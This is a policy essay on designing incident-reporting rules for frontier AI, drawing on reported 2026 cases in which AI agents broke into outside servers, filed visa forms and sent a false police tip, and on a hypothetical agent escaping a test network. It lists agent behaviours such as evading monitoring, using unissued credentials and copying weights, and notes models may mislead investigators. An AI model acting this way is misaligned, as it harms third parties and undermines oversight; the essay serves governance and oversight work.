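On 21 August, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted the law to require developers to meet tougher security standards and to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). Smaller rivals would find these safeguards harder to afford, so the request may also have been in OpenAI's commercial interest. But OpenAI's monitoring had failed in July, and a law that required only a report would not have fixed that.

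### Has enforcement changed what firms publish?

OpenAI mentioned a forthcoming technical report on 29 July, before the attorneys general sent their letter on 3 August. It presented a detailed timeline at a security conference on 5 August, and the full report followed three weeks later. The dates alone don't show that the letter prompted these disclosures. The wiki admission came one day after the researchers' report, and no agency had publicly asked for it.

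The opposite theory, that enforcement has frightened developers into silence, is no better supported so far. Anthropic still disclosed the visa forms and the false tip two months after the states' letter to OpenAI. California's suit was less than three weeks old in early December, and outsiders could not yet distinguish a company that had decided in November to stop publishing incidents from one that had none.

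Enforcement gives developers a reason to be wary of disclosure. The AI Office's requests and the planned investigations concern OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that disclosed first and said most. A rival could conclude that a long public report mainly attracts legal scrutiny. But the agencies may have chosen these companies for other reasons, since the Hugging Face breach was the most serious known incident and the victim had exposed it anyway. Agencies may also be questioning Meta and Google in private.

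Four developers over about five months provide too little evidence to separate these effects. During that period, the companies' models were getting better at hacking, their security teams were searching harder, and reporters and researchers were watching the companies. Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there were.

### What held up each report

Reporting deadlines don't appear to have mattered much in any of these cases. OpenAI published one day after it learned of its part in the Hugging Face breach, well within the 72 hours that New York will allow from January.

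| Incident | Main obstacle | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Detection, then a day to establish whose agents they were | Nine days from the start of the breach to OpenAI telling the victim |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Detection | About two months |
| Visa applications | Probably detection | Months between the first form and disclosure |
| DSEwiki and RubyGems | An unclear trigger | No formal report to the EU by mid-September |
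| Hugging Face breach, in California | The trigger, which requires injury or catastrophe | No report owed |

Attribution, or working out whose model was responsible, delayed OpenAI by only a day. It was the whole problem for Hugging Face, which had evidence of an attack but could not name the attacker.

The reporting trigger may have mattered more than the table suggests. On 5 July OpenAI found a compromise of its internal software service that its agents had caused. This would probably have counted as a control incident under the definition that federal agencies published in October. If that definition had been binding in July, with a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the compromise by 8 July, three days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The report might not have prevented anything. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, believing it had fixed the problem, so it would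 probably have told the agency that the incident was over.

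## How should a frontier AI reporting rule be designed?

No AI agent's escape from its limits has yet clearly met the definition of a reportable incident that California, New York and Illinois share, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). California may soon change that definition. Its November recommendations call for wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Whoever drafts the bill must decide how soon a developer reports, when the deadline starts, which events count, who receives the report, what protection the developer gets, and how to check the report.

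### A first notice that needs no investigation

A rule could require a single report, as in California and New York, or a series, as under the European Code. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, recommends starting with a notice within 24 hours of discovery that contains a brief narrative, the effects and the steps the developer has taken. When a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, American laboratories must already send the National Institutes of Health an account of what happened within 24 hours.

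Developers object that they cannot investigate that fast. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that deadlines that assume a finished analysis of the cause lead to premature, unreliable reports. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The studies of company accounts and Form 8-K support this warning, but it is more about what the first report must contain than when it is due. On the first day, a developer can report that its agent entered someone else's server, even if the developer does not yet know why.

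*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) presents a form for reporting incidents in stages. The reporter labels each report as initial, follow-up or final, and the agency assigns a number that links them. The reporter marks the dates and the numbers of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. Detailed technical information can wait for a later report.

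OpenAI's conduct in Australia suggests how firms may report incidents without such a rule. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached the government's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

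A workable schedule would require reports at 24 hours, 72 hours, 15 days and 60 days. The 72-hour and 15-day deadlines match New York's and California's, so one set of documents could serve both states. Each report should be due even if nothing has changed, because an agency can easily spot a missing report but cannot spot a correction that a company decided not to send.

Four reports take time from the people who are trying to contain the incident, so the first has to be short enough for someone else to fill in from the incident log. An early notice also helps only if someone reads it. The Forum points out that a duty to report does not give an agency the ability to respond, and Ortega proposes that both the company and the agency have contacts available around the clock. A state that cannot staff its side around the clock gains little by requiring notice within 24 hours.

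### Starting the clock at suspicion

A deadline that runs from when an incident occurs would be unfair to developers, which often learn of an escape much later. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July, so a 24-hour notice would have been due on 12 July, eight days before the company connected its agents to the attack. A deadline that runs from discovery is fairer but vaguer. An analysis of California's bill for the state Assembly even described the deadline as 15 days from the incident, although the law counts from discovery.

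The reporting clock should start when anyone responsible for testing or security has reason to suspect that the developer's own model was involved in a reportable event. This trigger resembles the European Code's and leaves little room to wait for a legal opinion. Warnings from outside the firm, such as a call from a victim, should start the clock just as automated alerts do. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

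A developer could still delay forming a suspicion by ignoring its alarms. To prevent this, the reporting clock could start once a high-severity alert has gone unread for three days, which is long enough to cover a weekend. The developer might respond by making its alarms less sensitive, so the rule should require it to record and explain every change to their settings.

Starting the reporting deadline when a firm suspects an incident will bring in false alarms. If six developers each filed ten notices a month and later retracted eight, the agency would receive 60 short notices a month, or about two a day. That would be only a nuisance, though over-reporting on the scale of American banks could overwhelm an agency.

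### Events that engineers can recognise

The proposals differ most over the trigger.

| Proposal | Events that developers would have to report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Current state laws | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe | Miss escapes that hurt nobody |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | All incidents, whatever their severity, and near misses | Could bury serious reports |
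| GovAI | Near misses, and incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | Needs a precise definition of a near miss |
| Ortega | Anything that weakens a claim in the developer's safety argument | Rewards developers for claiming little |
| Frontier Model Forum | Narrowly defined incidents, with near misses left to voluntary sharing | Depends on developers volunteering |

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2025), a research group at Georgetown University, notes that the few independent databases of AI incidents rely mainly on press and other public reports. They therefore miss incidents that never become public. Supporters of a broad reporting trigger also argue that harms that look trivial individually can be serious in total.

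GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published Zaheed Kara's brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* in September 2026. The brief focuses on escapes like the Hugging Face breach. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, victims, government testers and the companies' own announcements, even though several places already had reporting laws.

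Ortega would tie reporting to a document that developers must write before releasing a model, arguing that the model does not threaten national security. If a developer claims there that its model cannot help an amateur attack the power grid, and an amateur then uses it to do so, the developer must report. This gives staff a clearer test than asking whether an event "could plausibly" cause harm. Ortega concedes that developers would make as few claims as possible, and suggests that an agency review the documents. But the proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would not have covered an escape by an unreleased one.

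The Forum's objection to broad triggers is reasonable. Vague definitions lead companies to report different things, and too many reports make the important ones hard to find. The Forum also fears that compulsory reporting of near misses would discourage companies from sharing early warnings with each other. Its members have had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities since March 2025, and the Forum calls the first year's results promising. But four members later confirmed that their models had entered outside systems, and outsiders do not know whether the members had warned one another.

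Other industries have found a way to cover near misses without being vague. Nuclear operators report specific events, such as the loss of a safety system. In 2024 the operator of a plant in Connecticut told the NRC that a secondary containment building had not worked for eight hours, though nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down. Laboratories must report an escaped organism even if it came nowhere near infecting anyone. A list for AI could contain events that an engineer would recognise in a log. An agent:

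- enters a computer or account outside the limits its operator set;
- uses a password or access key that nobody gave it;
- disables or evades monitoring;
- copies model weights to somewhere they do not belong;
- contacts an outsider, or submits something to one, without permission.

Any such event that affected someone outside the developer, or gave an agent control of the developer's working systems, would require a 24-hour notice. If an agent did the same things inside a sealed test, the incident would go into a monthly log, much as American carmakers report minor crashes of automated vehicles each month. The 24-hour rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach, the Medicare breach, the false police tip and the compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July. To meet the Forum's concern, sharing a warning with a competitor should not itself create a duty to report, but it should not remove an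 existing duty either.

The rule must also specify how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. For example, Anthropic's model filed 20 visa applications. If the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, the fine for hiding them could be up to $1 million or up to $20 million, depending on how they are counted. Treating repeated actions with the same cause as one incident, and requiring the developer to report how many there were, would keep reports readable while still allowing the penalty for hiding them to depend on the number.

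Even a good list applies only to the companies that the law covers. Matias and Zhang (*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, 2026) criticise New York for basing its law's scope on the cost and computing power of training. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June 2026 that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Once someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine, its developer has no logs of what it does. Matias and Zhang therefore also want reports from businesses that host and deploy models. That makes sense, but many of those businesses are small, and small firms often do not know they have a duty to report.

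### One agency to enforce and another to learn

Reports could go to a regulator that can punish violations or to a body without punitive powers, or two bodies could share the work. The aviation evidence favours a body separate from the regulator for reports from individuals, but an anonymous form cannot conceal a developer's identity when only a handful of companies could have had the incident.

A split would still help if the two bodies used the same report for different purposes. The regulator would check that the developer filed on time and would investigate concealment. A technical body with no power to issue fines would study why the agent behaved as it did, compare incidents across developers and publish the lessons. GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely with their rivals, so another company could repeat a mistake that a regulator already knows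 about.

The developer should file once, with one office that passes copies to the other agencies. Separate filings encourage the developer's lawyers to cut every account down to match the shortest. The main objection to separating the technical body from the regulator is that the developer will assume the body tells the regulator everything. A law could bar the body from passing on anything beyond the original report, except evidence of a crime or a continuing danger. The regulator would then miss some useful evidence, although it could demand the same logs from the developer.

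*Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's guide to putting California's law into practice, includes the sorting of incident information in its list of choices that will shape the system for years. Any expert body that reads the reports will face a practical difficulty, because in a field this small its members may well have worked with the people who wrote them. One of the guide's own writers now works at the California office that receives incident reports, another works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards on conflicts of interest.

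Countries also need to share what they learn from incidents. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot at a virtual meeting that involved the European Commission and 22 countries. Interested countries would agree on common categories of incident, exchange information securely, and find out what works before building anything larger, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Wong wants near misses included, and noted that governments and businesses come across failures when they use the models. The pilot could begin by giving every country the same ten invented incidents to classify and comparing the results. That would reveal no company's secrets, and if the countries disagreed about half the cases, they would know that their statistics were not yet worth combining.

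### A safe harbor that concealment forfeits

California does not stop a prosecutor from using an incident report against the developer that filed it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors first. That suits the evidence, because protection has often brought in more reports, but nobody has measured well whether it makes them more candid.

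A safe harbor encourages disclosure only to the extent that it removes a penalty firms would otherwise face. Fischer and Presta explain that American computer crime law requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted on its own. A developer may therefore face little punishment for the agent's escape. It has more to fear from lawsuits, lost customers and state attorneys general, so keeping the report out of court would encourage more candour than waiving the reporting agency's fines.

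The safe harbor should protect a developer only if it gives prompt first notice and complete updates, and a developer that hides a fact should lose all protection. The safe harbor also should not cover a failure that the developer already knew about and had not fixed. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission in May, and testing resumed after a compromise in July. If a prompt report had excused the later breach, the company would have had less reason to act on the earlier signs. GovAI wants developers to submit plans for fixing failures and agencies to check that developers follow those plans. The safe harbor could lapse if a developer missed a date in its plan.

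IAPS also suggests a kind of bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back gradually as they took part in good faith. Hiding an incident would then cost much more than it does under the state fines. Suppose a developer has deposited $100 million and would lose all of it for hiding an incident. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the developer would be better off reporting whenever that costs less than $25 million, compared with $250,000 under a $1 million fine. The agency would also already have the money if the company went bankrupt.

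But the threat of losing the deposit weakens as the agency returns the money. Once only $10 million remains, the threat can motivate reports that cost the developer up to $2.5 million, although the models are probably more dangerous by then. The agency would do better to keep the deposit for as long as the developer trains frontier models, and pay interest on it. A large deposit would keep out smaller companies, so the amount should grow with revenue.

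Safe harbors should bring in the most new information where the developer has the only evidence, as with the false police tip, which the police would probably never have traced. The case for leniency is weaker after an attack on a company that keeps good logs, because researchers may find such an incident by themselves, as they already have with others.

### Logs, demands for evidence and outside investigators

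Nobody can check a report if the developer has deleted the evidence. GovAI recommends that the law specify what developers must keep. Sidhu and colleagues suggest keeping a model's inputs and outputs, its version and settings, and a dated record of changes to its tools, permissions and safeguards, in a format that reveals tampering. Developers should keep these for at least a year. Anthropic disclosed in October that its model had filed visa forms as early as May, so a company that deleted its logs after 90 days could have lost the evidence of the earliest filings.

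Logs can contain users' private conversations, and Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that the detail an investigator needs conflicts with privacy. The conflict is milder for internal tests, which usually involve few outside users, so the longest retention periods could apply to their logs.

The agency also needs the power to demand evidence. Ortega would let it question the model involved, examine some of its internal workings and read the developer's documents, then require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. California's recommendations go further and would let the state order a model shut down in an emergency. A developer might hesitate to report if its first notice could lead to a shutdown of its main product, so a shutdown order should require evidence of a continuing danger.

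Someone the developer did not choose should investigate serious incidents. The outside review of the Hugging Face breach was valuable, but OpenAI limited it to seven days in July. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. One recently signed California law will create a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and another will create a state registry of AI auditors.

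Random checks would also help. Suppose a developer's monitors recorded 10,000 serious alerts in a year and an auditor examined 300 of them. If the developer had hidden 50 incidents, the auditor would have a 78% chance of finding at least one. If it had hidden five, the chance would be only 14%. An audit of this size can detect frequent concealment but will usually miss rare cases, so the auditor should also run its own detection software over all the logs.

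Investigators should be wary of a model's own account of an incident. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results, can give the model an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific method for minimising this. Records that the model could not alter are better evidence than its account.

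### One incident, four reports

A hypothetical case shows how the schedule would work. At 6 p.m. on Friday 4 June 2027, a developer starts an internal test of how well an unreleased model can manage a computer network. At 2:10 a.m. on Saturday, an agent gets out of the test network and logs in to a freight company's server. At 10 a.m. on Monday 7 June, an engineer notices an unfamiliar address in the logs and suspects the agent. The reporting deadlines run from that time. The developer stops the test at 10:12 and calls the freight company that afternoon.

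| Field | 24 hours (8 June) | 72 hours (10 June) | 15 days (22 June) | 60 days (6 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model involved | Known: unreleased model, build 41 | No change | No change | No change |
| Start of the incident | Estimated: between 6 p.m. Friday and 10 a.m. Monday | Known: 2:10 a.m. Saturday | No change | No change |
| Is the agent still active? | Known: no, stopped 10:12 a.m. Monday | No change | No change | No change |
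| Owner of the server told? | Known: yes, 4 p.m. Monday | No change | No change | No change |
| Outside servers entered | Estimated: 1 to 3 | Known: 1 | Known: 2 (corrected 17 June) | No change |
| Files copied | Unknown; answer due 10 June | Estimated: 0 to 4,000 | Estimated: 120 to 180 | Known: 143 |
| People harmed | Unknown; answer due 10 June | Unknown; answer due 22 June | Known: none | No change |
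| Earlier warnings | Unknown; answer due 10 June | Known: an alert at 2:14 a.m. Saturday, unread until Monday | No change | No change |
| How the agent got out | Unknown; answer due 22 June | Estimated: a faulty proxy server | Known: a proxy setting that staff changed on 1 June for another test | No change |
| Why it entered a real company's server | Unknown; answer due 6 August | No change | No change | Partly unknown: it did so in 14 of 50 replays; answer due 5 October |
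| Remedy | Known: similar tests paused | No change | Known: proxy blocks all unlisted addresses | Known: outside tester confirmed the repair on 28 July |

(A proxy server is a computer that passes traffic between a private network and the internet.)

The first notice has five unknowns, but the agency could already use it to check that the freight company knows about the intrusion and to ask other developers whether their agents have done anything similar. The range given on 10 June, up to 4,000 files, is wide because the developer knows only what the stolen login could open. The question about earlier warnings has its own line, so the developer cannot file a truthful narrative that leaves out the unread alert. The final report still contains an unknown, with a new date, because engineers may not fully understand a model's behaviour even after two months.

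One entry marked as known turned out to be wrong. The developer corrected it five days before the next report was due:

> **Correction to report 0417, filed 17 June 2027.** The number of outside servers entered was 2, not 1. On 16 June an engineer found a second server, belonging to the same freight company, in a second agent's log. The developer had searched only the first agent's log before marking the figure as known. Nobody at the developer knew of the second server before 16 June.

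The search also produced a false alarm. On Wednesday 9 June, engineers saw that the agent had connected to what looked like a bank's server, and the developer filed a separate notice. It withdrew that notice the following week:

> **Retraction of report 0418, filed 14 June 2027.** The address belongs to a decoy that a contractor runs for the developer's tests, not to a bank. The contractor confirmed this on 14 June, and its connection records are attached. The developer has told the bank. This retraction does not affect report 0417.

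The agency would keep the retracted notice and the explanation on file so that it could later check whether the incident was real.

Current laws might not require any of these reports, because nobody was hurt and the developer could argue that the European exemption for testing applies.

### Which errors to excuse

The agency should not punish the developer for retracting the bank notice, since a fine would encourage it to wait until it was certain before reporting. Nor should it punish a range that turns out to be wrong if the developer explained how it reached the range, because even careful estimates are sometimes wrong. A developer whose ranges contain the true figure 90% of the time has a 65% chance of missing at least once in ten estimates, but only a 7% chance of missing three or more times. Three misses in ten would therefore justify asking how the developer makes its estimates, but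 one would not.

The mistake about the second server is harder to judge, because the developer marked a figure as known after an incomplete search but admitted the reason within a day of finding out. A warning would be enough the first time. The form could prevent most such mistakes by requiring the developer to list which logs it had searched before marking anything as known.

Concealment should bring a heavy penalty and the loss of all protection. In this case, the developer would be concealing something if it marked earlier warnings as unknown even though its on-call engineer had read the alert on Sunday, or if it found the second server on 16 June and didn't mention it until August. Deleting the agents' logs would be as bad, and so would telling staff not to search them. If developers could forbid searches, they could remain honestly ignorant for as long as they liked.

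A small daily fine for late reports would encourage developers to report on time. It would need to stay far enough below the penalty for not reporting that a developer who missed the deadline still had a reason to file.

### What is different about AI

Regulators with older reporting systems learn partly by counting reports. A drug regulator with a million reports can notice that one medicine causes more liver failures than another. A frontier AI agency might receive a few dozen serious reports a year from a handful of companies. That would be too few to show reliable trends, so the agency would have to learn by studying each case closely.

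Unlike air crash investigators, the developer can repeat the incident by running the same model many times with the same instructions. In the freight case the agent entered the server in 14 of 50 replays, which puts the true rate between about 17% and 42%. The developer could then change one safeguard and see whether the rate fell. Replays are imperfect copies, because the outside server will have changed and engineers need to build a substitute. A model might also behave differently if it detects that the substitute is a test.

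A developer may also fail to recognise an incident as its own, while the victim cannot tell whose agent attacked it. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to attribute agents to their developers. A simple step would be to keep a confidential register of the network addresses developers use for tests. When a company reported an attack, the agency could look up the address and call the developer the same day. This would not work if the agent had attacked from a computer it had taken over, so the agency would still need to compare victims' reports with developers' logs by hand.

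Finally, publishing a full account of an AI incident can be dangerous. A report on how an agent broke into a server, for example, may describe a flaw that thousands of other servers still have. The technical details should therefore go in a confidential annex. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement allows members to use what they learn from each other only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or detecting threats, and a public agency could set the same condition for the annex. The agency should publish the annex once the owners of the affected systems have had time to fix the flaw. The law should set a deadline for publication so that the developer cannot keep an embarrassing cause secret indefinitely.
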